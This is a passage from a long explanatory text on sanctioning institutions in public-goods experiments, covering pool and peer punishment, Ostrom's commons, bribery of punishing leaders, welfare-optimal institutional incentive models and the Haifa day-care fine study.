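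Most players avoided sanctions at first, and that choice paid off in the first round. Free-riders earned 49.7 tokens in the sanction-free group and only 30.2 in the sanctioning group. Some players copied the successful free-riders, whose numbers grew in round two. But free-riding pays only while others contribute. If everyone in the sanction-free group free-rides, they each earn 40 tokens, whereas members of a sanctioning group with full contributions and no fines each earn 52. From round five onwards, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the sanction-free group. A selfish player who could see these payoffs would move to the sanctioning group and start contributing.

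Large groups can also share the cost of deterrence. In a group of 12, a contributed token returns 0.13 to its owner, so a member who withholds all 20 tokens gains about 17.3. The other members can more than cancel that gain by spending only six tokens between them, roughly half a token each, to remove 18 from the member who withheld.

When players moved from the sanction-free group to the sanctioning group, 80% of them raised their contributions, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. The sanctioning group's cooperation therefore can't be explained entirely by the kind of people it attracted, although the first players to choose sanctions were unusually cooperative.

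Payoffs explain why people migrated much better than they explain why people punished. A selfish newcomer should contribute and let others pay for the fines, yet 63% of newcomers punished as soon as they arrived. Gürerk attributes this to conformity with the local custom. Punishing was inexpensive by the last ten rounds, when high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who did not, because hardly anyone still needed punishing.

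Gürerk's dissertation also tested punishments and rewards separately. A group that could only punish did as well as one with both options, while contributions in a group that could only reward started fairly high and then declined. Cooperators mostly rewarded other cooperators, which did little to change free-riders' behaviour. In another experiment, a team leader chose between rewarding and punishing the other members. Almost all leaders began with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishment, and cooperation collapsed in the teams that still used rewards.

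Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment exactly, with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. These were the results in the final round:

| Laboratory | Share choosing sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Payoff with sanctions | Payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 96.5% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
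| Utrecht | 91.7% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 91.7% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88.2% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83.3% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81.3% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Oxford | 63.9% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five laboratories met all the criteria the team registered in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in payoffs was too small to distinguish from chance, and in Oxford too few players chose sanctions. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate well. More than half the players in every laboratory chose them in the first round, compared with 37% in the original study.

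The early losses did replicate. In Oxford, the sanctioning group earned about 7 fewer tokens per player than the other group in each of the first few rounds but about 3 more in each later round, so it needed roughly 16 rounds to break even.

The pandemic forced Lo Iacono and colleagues to drop planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi sessions would have been especially useful, because Herrmann and colleagues had found that punishment did not raise contributions in Muscat and Riyadh. Lo Iacono and colleagues do cite a similar experiment in Turkey, by Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi, that supported the original findings.

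### Paying for the police in advance

In pool punishment, players pay into a fund for fining free-riders before they know whether there will be any, so they pay even when nobody free-rides. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying for a police force, and compare peer punishment to taking the law into one's own hands.

Their model, first published in 2010, tests whether selfish players would set up such a fund. In their simulations, random groups of five form from a population of 100. A contributor pays 1 unit, which the game triples and divides among the other four, so everyone earns 2 if all contribute. Players can also pay 0.7 into the fund, and each such payment adds 0.7 to the fine on every free-rider. Anyone may stay out of the game and earn 1. Players copy others who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random, without planning ahead.

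Suppose the other four members of a group all contribute and pay into the fund. The fifth has these options:

| Choice of the fifth player | Fund fines only free-riders | Fund also fines those who do not pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute and pay into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contribute but skip the fund | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Free-ride | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the fund fines only free-riders, players who don't pay into it earn 0.7 more than those who do. Others copy them, the fund runs out of money and free-riding becomes profitable. Once nearly everyone free-rides, free-riders earn nothing and players do better by not taking part. A few contributors can then find one another and start cooperating again, which restarts the cycle. If the fund also fines those who don't pay into it, nobody gains by deviating and the cycle stops.

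Sigmund and colleagues worked out how often each strategy would prevail in the long run if players always copied higher earners and rarely experimented. For a population of 100, their formulas give these shares:

| Punishment available | Second-order free-riders not punished | Second-order free-riders punished |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | 14% pay into the fund | 100% pay into the fund |
| Peer punishment only | 94% punish | 94% punish |
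| Both | 95% peer punishers, 0.3% fund payers | 100% pay into the fund |

Second-order punishment is essential for the fund but makes no difference to peer punishers because, as long as everyone contributes, they can't tell who would fail to punish. The stable outcome is also the poorer one, because players earn 1.3 each instead of the 2 they would earn if all contributed and no punishment was needed. They permanently give up 35% of their payoff to maintain a fund that has nobody to punish.

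Neither kind of punishment survives in the model if players have to take part in the game. The population then consists of free-riders, because nobody can escape universal free-riding by staying out. This limits how far the model applies to problems such as climate change, from which no country can withdraw.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested these predictions on 20 groups of five people. Each player could contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1, and could also pay €0.50 for what the instructions called police. Each payment for the police added €1 to the fine. In the first ten rounds of the main game, only free-riders could be fined. In the next 15, contributors who had not paid for the police could be fined too, so a contributor who kept the €0.50 when the four others had paid lost €4.

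In the groups that could use both kinds of punishment, a majority of players paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost vanished. As in the model, players became poorer. In the groups with only the police, average payoffs fell by about a third when second-order punishment began.

The size of that loss depends on prices the researchers chose. Full cooperation earned each player €1.05 without police and €0.55 with everyone paying for them, only €0.15 more than the €0.40 for staying out. Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge that they could have made the police cheap, but then they couldn't have told whether people preferred stability or a high payoff. The groups with both kinds of punishment had already cooperated well without second-order punishment, so adding it meant paying a great deal for a small reduction in free-riding. Once most members pay, though,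 anyone who stops alone risks being punished.

The experimenters decided whether the police in that experiment would fine non-payers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) came closer to letting players choose an authority in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*. In each of 50 rounds, 238 students in Vienna chose between a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment, one with punishment by a fund, and not playing. In nine of the 18 populations the fund fined only free-riders, and in the other nine it also fined players who hadn't paid into it.

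The fund prevailed in six of the nine populations where it fined people who didn't pay into it, and in none of the nine where it didn't fine them. Each version started with about a third of the players. By the last round, that share had risen to 63% where the fund fined non-payers and fallen to 19% where it didn't. Players who chose the version that didn't fine non-payers paid into the fund in only 54 of 1,149 decisions. Overall, players contributed to the common good in 88% of decisions in populations offered the version that fined non-payers, compared with 49% in the others.

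These players gave up almost no earnings in exchange for stability. The most that everyone could earn was 5 units a round with peer punishment and 4.5 with the fund, which had running costs. Where the fund was strict, players earned an average of 4.49 with peer punishment and 4.46 with the fund. Under peer punishment, some players free-rode and others spent money fining them, which wasted about as much as the fund cost to run.

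### Commons that have lasted

Real communities have been paying for their own enforcement for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined common-pool resources, such as pastures, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries, which many people use and each user depletes for the rest. She described groups that had kept such resources from ruin without government control or division into private property, although economists had generally expected that one or the other would be necessary.

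The Swiss village of Törbel, for example, has had a rule since 1517 that no one may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half of each fine. Compliance is easy to check because a farmer's winter hay supply is hard to hide. The official's share of the fines pays for the checking, but it also gives the official a reason to invent offences. That may be less of a danger in a village where everyone knows how many cows their neighbours have.

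In Ostrom's long-lived cases, the monitors are often users or answer to the users, and sanctions are often graduated, so a first offence brings a small penalty and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones. Among people who will meet for decades, a small first fine shows the offender that somebody is watching and reassures the others that cheats get caught. It also does little harm if the monitor has made a mistake. But it would not deter a payoff maximiser who planned to cheat once and leave.

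In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) ran laboratory experiments in which participants drew on a shared resource and could talk, sanction each other, or do both. Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture, reports that isolated, anonymous participants took too much, and that letting them talk reduced this and raised their joint earnings. This result runs against Thomas Hobbes's claim, to which the 1992 title alludes, that covenants without the sword are mere words. Sanctions without talk did much less for net earnings, because participants spent so much on fines. Groups did best when they talked and then adopted a sanctioning system of their own.

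Later researchers were less convinced that punishment adds anything. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2016) tested peer punishment in a game with nonlinear costs and benefits, like those of many fisheries and forests. Punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not participants could talk, while talking helped considerably. This fits Alsobay and colleagues' finding that communication best predicted when punishment would help, but goes further, because punishment was unnecessary in this game once people could talk.

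A handful of long-lived commons is enough to show that users can govern a resource without a government or private owners, but not that graduated sanctions are why those commons lasted. Suppose 80% of surviving commons had graduated sanctions. If 80% of collapsed commons had them too, the sanctions would not be associated with survival, and this is hard to check because collapsed commons leave fewer records. Ostrom reduced this problem by including some failed and fragile commons, which lacked many of the features of the successful ones, but these were also few and not a random sample. Causation could also run the other way, because the users of a pasture that has stayed productive for 400 years can afford to pay a monitor.

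In the 1970s, Ostrom and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by comparing American police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in several cities. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones across their measures, so an authority that everyone funds need not be large.

### Bribing the punisher

Sigmund and colleagues did not address who oversees the punishing authority, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded corruption. Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017) studied corruption in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, an experiment with 274 people in Canada who played in groups of four to seven.

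Each player had ten points to keep or put into a common pot. In every round, the computer picked one player at random as leader and gave them a fixed tax fund to spend on punishing the others. In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader, who could then either accept a player's offer, punish that player or do nothing. The instructions avoided the word "bribe".

A selfish leader should prefer bribes to contributions. When another player puts a point in the pot, the leader gets back 0.3 or 0.6 of a point, depending on the version of the game, but a point offered as a bribe gives the leader a full point. The leader therefore gains more by punishing people for not bribing than for not contributing. If the bribe is smaller than the fine, both the player and the leader are better off than if the leader had imposed the fine, but nothing goes into the pot.

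Contributions fell by 25% when bribery was possible, a loss of 1.4 points per player per round. The researchers also varied the leader's power, so that each point of tax the leader spent on punishment removed either one or three points from the target. More powerful leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. When the return from the pot was low, a stronger leader raised contributions without bribery but reduced them with it. The power to punish helps leaders pursue whatever aim they have, and bribery had changed their aim.

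Muthukrishna and colleagues then tried two forms of transparency. Partial transparency showed everyone what the leader had contributed to the pot. Full transparency also showed the contributions and bribes of each player, without names, and what the leader did in response. The effects on contributions, in standard deviations, were:

| Return from the pot and strength of leader | Effect of allowing bribery | Further effect of partial transparency | Further effect of full transparency |
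|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Low return, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| High return, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High return, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency undid most of the damage when leaders were strong and the return was low, and roughly half of it or more when the return was high. It had no effect when leaders were weak and the return was low, and partial transparency made matters worse in that case. The researchers attribute this to players discovering how little their leaders were contributing. Conditional cooperators who learn this give less themselves, and a weak leader can't force them to give more.

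The warning that transparency may backfire has received more attention than these results justify. Transparency did harm in one of four settings, and only in one of its two forms. That harm was half as large as the damage bribery had already done there. Full transparency helped in the other three settings. A cautious designer might conclude that publishing what officials do is usually worthwhile, but that publishing only how little they contribute is risky if nobody can make them contribute more.

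Another remedy forced leaders to put their entire endowment into the pot, on the theory that they would then care about its success. But this does not change the selfish calculation, because another player's point is still worth 0.3 or 0.6 to the leader if it goes into the pot and 1 if it is paid as a bribe. Muthukrishna and colleagues say that this treatment needs further study.

They also found that leaders who had grown up in more corrupt countries were somewhat more willing to accept bribes, while those whose family heritage was in such countries were less willing. These are correlations among people living in Canada, many of them immigrants or the children of immigrants, who may differ from people who stayed in those countries. A more important limitation for design is that the experiment picked a new leader at random each round. Players could not keep an honest leader or remove a corrupt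 one, so the experiment does not test elections or dismissal, two of the most common defences against bribery.

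## Calculating the cheapest and the best incentive: a model of a paying institution

Sigmund and colleagues' fund had to raise its money from the players it policed. If an institution instead has its own budget, as a government or a charity does, researchers can calculate for simple games how much it must spend and whether the cheapest incentive is also the best one for the group.

They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who earn more, as in Sigmund and colleagues' simulations. From time to time, a player X compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player Y. In the usual version, the probability that X copies Y is

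1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (Y's payoff − X's payoff))).

The selection intensity β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0, X copies Y with a probability of 50%, whatever the payoffs. If Y earns one unit more than X, the probability is 52% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and almost 100% at β = 10. Occasionally a player also switches strategy at random, which theorists call a mutation.

### The minimum payment

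In the donation game, a cooperator pays c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. Suppose everyone in a population of N plays against everyone else, and i of them cooperate. A defector meets all i cooperators and earns i × b/(N − 1) on average. A cooperator meets only the other i − 1 and pays c every time, so earns (i − 1) × b/(N − 1) − c. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore

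δ = −(c + b/(N − 1)).

This gap is the same however many people cooperate, which makes the game unusually easy to analyse. With b = 2, c = 1 and N = 100, cooperators earn 1.02 less than defectors.

Now suppose the institution spends θ on each cooperator, and each unit spent raises the cooperator's payoff by a units. The payoff gap becomes δ + aθ. At a = 1 the cooperator receives the full payment, and at a = 0.8 a fifth of it is lost.

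If mutations are very rare, the population nearly always consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Once in a while somebody switches, and the new strategy either spreads to everyone or dies out. While it is spreading, the number of cooperators is e^(β(δ + aθ)) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. Multiplying this ratio over the N − 1 mixed states, from one cooperator to N − 1, gives the relative chances of the two kinds of takeover. If ω is the share of time that the population cooperates in the long run, then

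ω/(1 − ω) = e^(β(N − 1)(δ + aθ)).

Taking logarithms gives the smallest payment that achieves a chosen ω:

θ = (1/a) × [ln(ω/(1 − ω))/(β(N − 1)) − δ].

The −δ cancels the cooperator's disadvantage, and the logarithmic term adds a margin because players don't always copy the higher earner. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) prints this formula without dividing δ by a, but the division follows from the paper's preceding equation. The error matters when payments are inefficient. With the numbers below and a = 0.5, the correct payment for 99% cooperation is 2.97. The printed formula gives 1.95, which would produce about 39% cooperation.

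Take b = 2, c = 1, N = 100, β = 0.1 and a = 1. Without an incentive, the population cooperates about 0.004% of the time. A payment of 1.02 makes the two strategies equally profitable and raises this to 50%. A payment of 1.24 achieves 90%, and 1.48 achieves 99%. At β = 1, a payment of 1.07 is enough for 99%, because players who copy higher earners more reliably need a smaller margin. (The text of *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* has this the wrong way round, although its formula agrees.)

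### What the payment does to welfare

Taking 1.48 from each defector changes the gap as much as giving 1.48 to each cooperator, so it produces the same amount of cooperation, but the effects on welfare are very different. Each cooperator adds b − c = 1 to the group's total. A reward with a = 1 transfers money without loss, while a penalty with an efficiency of 1 costs both the institution and the defector 1.48 for each defector punished.

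| Cooperators out of 100 | Spent on rewards | Net welfare with rewards | Spent on penalties | Net welfare with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 134 | −257 |
| 50 | 74 | 50 | 74 | −98 |
| 99 | 147 | 99 | 1.5 | 96 |

With 50 cooperators, the two schemes cost the institution the same, but penalties leave the group 148 units worse off. With 99 cooperators, penalties save the institution almost its entire budget and leave the group only 3 units worse off.

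The penalty in this model lowers welfare more than a fine would, because nobody receives what the defector loses. If the institution collected the money and returned it to the population, net welfare with 50 cooperators would be −24 rather than −98. Fines, which Becker argued are roughly costless transfers, would therefore remove half of the waste, but not the cost of imposing them.

### From minimising cost to maximising welfare

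Researchers first looked for the cheapest incentive. In 2018, Han and Tran-Thanh formulated the problem as guaranteeing a chosen level of cooperation at the lowest expected cost. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* describes how they compared paying every cooperator all the time with paying only while cooperators are scarce. In 2021, Duong and Han derived the exact cost of paying every cooperator all the time.

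The institution could save money by paying only while cooperators are scarce. If it stops paying once there are more than t cooperators, each payment has to be (N − 1)/t times as large to achieve the same ω. With t = 50, the payment for 99% cooperation rises from 1.48 to 2.94, but a fully cooperative population costs nothing, instead of 148 per period. However, once payments stop, defectors again earn more than cooperators and spread until there are few enough cooperators for payments to resume. The population can therefore hover around 50 cooperators for a long time. The formula still gives 99% because it depends only on which strategy eventually takes over, not on how long that takes.

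*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) argues that an institution should maximise net welfare instead of cooperation or savings. In simulations with 50 players, β = 0.1 and one random switch per thousand updates, equally efficient rewards and penalties produced the same cooperation, but rewards left welfare positive over a much wider range of settings. Welfare was often highest with a moderate incentive. It peaked at a payoff increase of about 1.2 for rewards with an efficiency of 0.7, with roughly 50% cooperation, and at a payoff reduction of about 1.6 for penalties with an efficiency of 3, with roughly 80% cooperation.

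Han and colleagues also found that peer punishment usually produced more cooperation but less welfare than peer reward, much as in laboratory experiments. More powerful peer punishment generally reduced welfare further.

An institution that wants 99% cooperation at the lowest cost pays only the minimum needed to reach it. One that wants the highest welfare may accept less cooperation if a is below 1. If a is above 1, each extra unit it pays creates more than a unit of value, so it should keep paying even after everyone cooperates. This last result has little to do with cooperation, because paying defectors would also create more value than it costs.

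### One best payment, several, or none

Nguyen and colleagues turned these simulations into theorems for the donation game and the public goods game. Their welfare function multiplies the net value of each cooperator, which is b − c − (1 − a)θ in the donation game, by the number of cooperators added up over time.

At a = 1, welfare has a single peak as the payment increases. When a is above 1 and selection is strong enough, welfare can rise, fall and rise again, so an institution that raises its payment gradually might stop at the first peak and miss larger gains beyond it.

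Below 1, the best reward is either zero or close to −δ/a, the payment that just cancels the cooperator's disadvantage. The distance from −δ/a shrinks in proportion to 1/(aβ). For b = 2, c = 1, N = 100 and a = 0.8, −δ/a is 1.28. Nguyen and colleagues found that zero was best under weak selection, but that the best payment jumped close to 1.28 once β passed a threshold. A small payment wastes money without changing who earns more, so the institution should pay either close to −δ/a or nothing.

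Zero is also best when too much of the payment goes to waste. The critical efficiency in the donation game is

a* = (c(N − 1) + b)/(Nb),

which is 0.505 in the example. At exactly this efficiency, the waste from a payment of −δ/a equals the whole benefit of cooperation. Below a*, welfare can still have a second peak at a higher payment if selection is strong, but that peak lies where welfare is already negative, so paying nothing is better. Suppose a = 0.5 and the institution pays the 2.97 needed for 99% cooperation. Each cooperator adds 1 to the total and wastes 1.48. A population of 100 cooperators then has a net welfare of −48, compared with zero for 100 defectors whom everybody leaves alone.

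The best penalty is likewise either zero or near the level that cancels the disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that it is zero at b = 2 and c = 1. They found that it is above zero mainly when the benefit of cooperation is exceptionally large compared with its cost, as with b = 5 and c = 0.2.

They also proved a condition under which rewards are always better than penalties that have the same effect on payoffs. In a population of 100, rewards are better than equally efficient penalties if the efficiency of both is at least 0.087. If rewards have an efficiency of at least 0.544, they are better however efficient the penalties are. According to the paper's abstract, the result holds for any given budget, but the theorem compares schemes with the same effect, not the same cost. In the table above, the same effect can cost 147 units as a reward and 1.5 as a penalty.

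### Why the accounting period matters

In these theorems, the result that penalties look almost useless depends on which periods count towards welfare. Nguyen and colleagues start with a population in which one player differs from everyone else and is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. They add up welfare until the population is uniform again, so states in which the population spends more time have more weight. They leave out the time the population spends as 100 cooperators or 100 defectors, which is nearly all of the time if mutations are rare.

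This explains the odd result that, at a = 1, larger rewards eventually reduce welfare even though they waste nothing. A larger reward gets the population to full cooperation sooner, and welfare is no longer counted after that point. Han and colleagues averaged over every state, including the uniform ones, and found that welfare levelled off instead of falling.

The omission also hides most of the benefit of a successful incentive. Under very strong selection with N = 100, a sufficient reward raises the count of cooperators over time by only 19% compared with no reward, even though in the long run it takes the population from permanent defection to permanent cooperation.

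The long-run average is easy to work out when mutations are very rare, because the population cooperates fully for a share ω of the time and defects fully for the rest. For b = 2, c = 1, N = 100, β = 0.1 and a target of 99%, average net welfare per period is:

| Efficiency of both schemes | Rewards | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 96 |
| 0.5 | −48 | 95 |

With no incentive, the average is almost zero. Penalties now do clearly better than rewards at efficiencies of 0.8 and 0.5, where rewards should be better according to the theorem. Part of every reward is wasted, and the institution has to keep paying rewards for as long as people cooperate.

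A penalty that is too small does far more harm than a reward that is too small. If the institution spends 0.5 per defector at an efficiency of 1, the population cooperates less than 1% of the time and average welfare is about −99, because the institution keeps punishing nearly everyone. A reward of 0.5 achieves just as little cooperation but costs almost nothing, since hardly anyone collects it. This is one reason rewards do well in comparisons across a wide range of settings. An institution that doesn't know what cooperation costs people would be safer with rewards, at least at first.

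*Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives* justifies counting only mixed states as an approximation for a medium timescale, long enough for one strategy to take over but too short for the next mutation to appear. That would suit a temporary campaign to change a habit, but the long-run average is a better guide for a permanent institution. Nguyen and colleagues expect that different assumptions about where mutations appear could substantially change the best policy.

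### Switching from rewards to penalties

An institution can also combine reward and punishment. In the mixed scheme that several of these papers analyse, it counts the cooperators each period and either rewards all of them or punishes all the defectors, whichever is cheaper. If both are equally efficient, it rewards until half the population cooperates and punishes after that. In the example with an efficiency of 1, this limits spending to 74 units in any period, compared with as much as 148 under reward or punishment alone.

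Nguyen and colleagues leave the welfare of mixed schemes to future work, but their formulas already imply when to switch. A reward that raises a payoff by one unit wastes (1 − a)/a, and a penalty that lowers one by a unit wastes (1 + p)/p, where p is the efficiency of penalties. If a and p are equal, the waste is the same when the share of cooperators is

(1 + a)/2.

At an efficiency of 0.8, an institution that cares about welfare should therefore keep rewarding until 90% of people cooperate, whereas one that minimises its own spending would switch at 50%. At an efficiency of 1, the institution that cares about welfare should never switch, because the reward wastes nothing. Switching changes only the amount wasted, since both schemes shift the payoff gap equally.

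### Neighbours instead of a crowd

Everyone in these calculations meets everyone else, but most people deal mainly with neighbours or colleagues. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies regular networks, in which every player has the same number of neighbours. The cheapest reward policy and the cheapest penalty policy were identical and constant over time, so the institution had no reason to start with large incentives and reduce them later.

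Placing players in a network can lower or raise the incentive needed. Lim and Capraro (2021), in *A Synergy of Institutional Incentives and Networked Structures in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, analysed a trust game in which an investor decides whether to trust a partner. An honest partner leaves both with r, while a dishonest one takes 1 and leaves the investor with −1. A tax funds an institution that fines dishonesty. In a large population without a network, the expected fine must exceed 1 − r. At r = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5, but it falls to 0.25 if each player has four neighbours, because honest players form clusters and benefit from each other. At r = 0.1, a network with three neighbours per player raises the threshold from 0.9 to about 1.07. Lim and Capraro found that networks helped over a wider range of conditions than they hindered.

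A network also lets the institution choose whom to pay. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Under the global scheme, the institution paid every cooperator whenever the total number of cooperators fell below a threshold. This worked only if the threshold was very close to the whole population. Under the local scheme, the institution paid only cooperators with too few cooperating neighbours, which was more cost-efficient. With a threshold of three neighbours and cooperation above 90%, a payment of about 2.6 per cooperator minimised total spending, while 3.0 maximised welfare. The gap is modest and comes from one set of payoffs, but it shows that the cheapest payment need not be the best even when a = 1.

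### Paying the people who punish

People in real groups also reward and punish one another. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) added two types of player to the grid: cooperators who pay to punish defectors, and cooperators who pay to reward other cooperators. The institution could reward or punish any combination of types.

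Rewarding punishers raised cooperation, and rewarding both punishers and rewarders raised it most. Peer rewarders were better for welfare because their payments gave others more than they cost. Paying ordinary cooperators did not raise cooperation and sometimes reduced it. Because these cooperators are second-order free-riders, subsidising them helps them displace the players who limit defection.

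That last result depends on the size of the subsidy. The institution paid 1 unit per targeted player, but against a cooperator, a defector earned 5 and another cooperator earned 3, so the subsidy covered only half of the gain from defecting. In the donation game, too, a payment below 1.02 leaves defection more profitable, while a larger one can sustain cooperation without any peer punishment. A designer with a small budget might therefore do better to support the enforcers.

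The institution's penalties helped only when they targeted defectors. Penalising peer punishers drove cooperation close to zero across the range of costs tested. This suggests that authorities risk undermining cooperation if they suppress vigilantes without replacing what they do. But the simulated peer punishers never attacked cooperators, whereas students studied by Herrmann and colleagues in Athens and Muscat did. An institution that subsidised such antisocial punishment would make matters worse.

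Defectors survived in every outcome. When sanctioning a peer lowered the sanctioner's payoff by 0.6 and changed the target's payoff by 1 or less, cooperation collapsed whichever types the institution rewarded or punished.

### What the institution has to know

All of these calculations assume that the institution knows how many people cooperate and who they are. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of each type. Cooperators then receive the reward 90% of the time and defectors 10% of the time, so the difference between their average payoffs changes by only 80% of the reward. The payment needed for 99% cooperation rises from 1.48 to 1.86. If defectors can pass as cooperators at no cost, no reward is large enough, as with the forged records in the token game.

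The institution also has no payoff of its own, so nobody can bribe it as players bribed the leaders in Muthukrishna and colleagues' experiment. A model with a corruptible official would have to treat the institution as another player, with strategies that can spread or die out.

Assuming that agents imitate one another rather than maximise their own payoff barely changes the minimum payment in the donation game. A payoff maximiser compares cooperating with defecting against the same 99 people, and cooperating lowers its payoff by exactly c = 1. An imitator compares a cooperator with a defector, who has one more cooperator to exploit, so the payoff gap is 1.02. The difference between the two amounts disappears as the population grows.

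The margin above that minimum is much less certain because it depends on β, which none of these papers estimates from human behaviour. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces the margin for 99% cooperation from 0.46 to 0.05. People can also anticipate a penalty before seeing anyone suffer it, as Fehr and Gächter's students seemed to do, whereas imitators respond only to payoffs that somebody has already received.

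The assumption that matters most for policy may be that δ stays fixed when the institution starts paying. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* partly relaxes this by letting δ depend on how many others cooperate. The minimum payment then uses the average δ over all the mixed states. But the incentive still cannot change how much people value cooperating, so these models cannot represent someone who cooperated willingly until the institution started paying for it.

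## The Haifa day-care fine

At the start of 1998, ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, did not fine parents for collecting their children late, and most parents came on time. Six of the centres then introduced a fine, and lateness doubled. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reported the experiment, which has become the standard example of crowding out, where a material incentive makes people less willing to act for non-material reasons. But the results are also consistent with parents caring only about their own payoff.

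### Twenty weeks of late parents

The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the parents' contract did not mention lateness. If a parent was late, a teacher waited with the child as part of the job. Few parents came after 4:30.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then picked six centres at random, where a notice announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least 10 minutes late. The owners added the fines to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and the teachers who stayed late got none of the money. After 12 weeks, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week were:

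| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The six centres had about 34 children each, so parents were late for roughly 5% of pick-ups before the fine, 10% during it and 11% after it.

The increase was gradual. In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late arrivals, slightly fewer than before, and four of the six improved. A manager who judged the fine after that week would have called it a success. The averages for the next three weeks were 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2.

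Late arrivals at the fined centres roughly doubled, from 1.6 a day to 3.3, but the number of days when a teacher had to stay late rose by less. If the late arrivals fell on random days, a teacher had to stay on about 80% of days before the fine and 96% during it. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that a second late parent adds almost no burden when a teacher is already waiting for the first, though the teacher has to wait until the last parent arrives.

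### What a selfish parent could have learned

The size of the fine can't explain the increase on its own, because lateness had previously been free. Ten shekels was 0.7% of the monthly fee, and half an hour of a baby-sitter's time would have cost 7.5 to 10 shekels, so many parents may have thought the fine reasonable value. But if nothing else had changed, a payoff maximiser would have been late as often as before or less often, and would have returned to the earlier rate of lateness when the fine ended.

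The fine may also have changed what parents knew. When a contract doesn't specify a penalty for lateness, parents have to guess, and the worst possibility is that the manager expels the child. Gneezy and Rustichini describe a game in which a severe manager can expel a child but a mild one can only impose a fine. Parents don't know which type they have, so they keep their lateness low enough that neither would bother to act. A manager who introduces a fine reveals that she is mild. Being late is worth more to the parents than the fine, so they then come as late as they like, and they continue to do so even if she removes the fine.

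Suppose being late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, and losing the child's place would cost 3,000. If the parent thinks another late pick-up carries a 1% risk of expulsion, being late costs 30 shekels on average, so the parent comes on time. Once the parent concludes from the fine that there is no such risk, being late costs only the 10-shekel fine, so the parent comes late. When the fine ends, being late costs nothing. This account also fits the slow rise in lateness, since parents could test the managers a little more each week and find that nothing worse happened.

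This result follows from the model's assumption that severe managers can expel families but can't fine them. A real manager could fine a family first and expel it later, so parents might just as easily have read the notice as a first warning.

The better-known explanation doesn't assume that parents are selfish. It holds that parents at first saw the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse. The fine made the extra time look like a service for sale, so they bought as much as they wanted. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, teaches the experiment this way.

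Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either the informational or the norm-based account. Their norm-based account assumes three norms: people should use favours sparingly but may buy services freely, a fine is a price, and something once sold remains a commodity even when its price falls to zero. They found some support for this account in another experiment, where people promised 0.10 shekels for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people promised no bonus.

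| What the fine did | When the fine starts | When the fine ends | Could a pure payoff maximiser behave this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a small cost and changed nothing else | Lateness falls or stays the same | Lateness returns to its old level | Yes, but the Haifa parents didn't |
| Revealed that the penalty for lateness is mild | Lateness rises as parents test the limit | Lateness stays high or rises further | Yes |
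| Turned an obligation into a purchase | Lateness rises | Lateness stays high if the old norm does not recover | No |

### The arithmetic of crowding out

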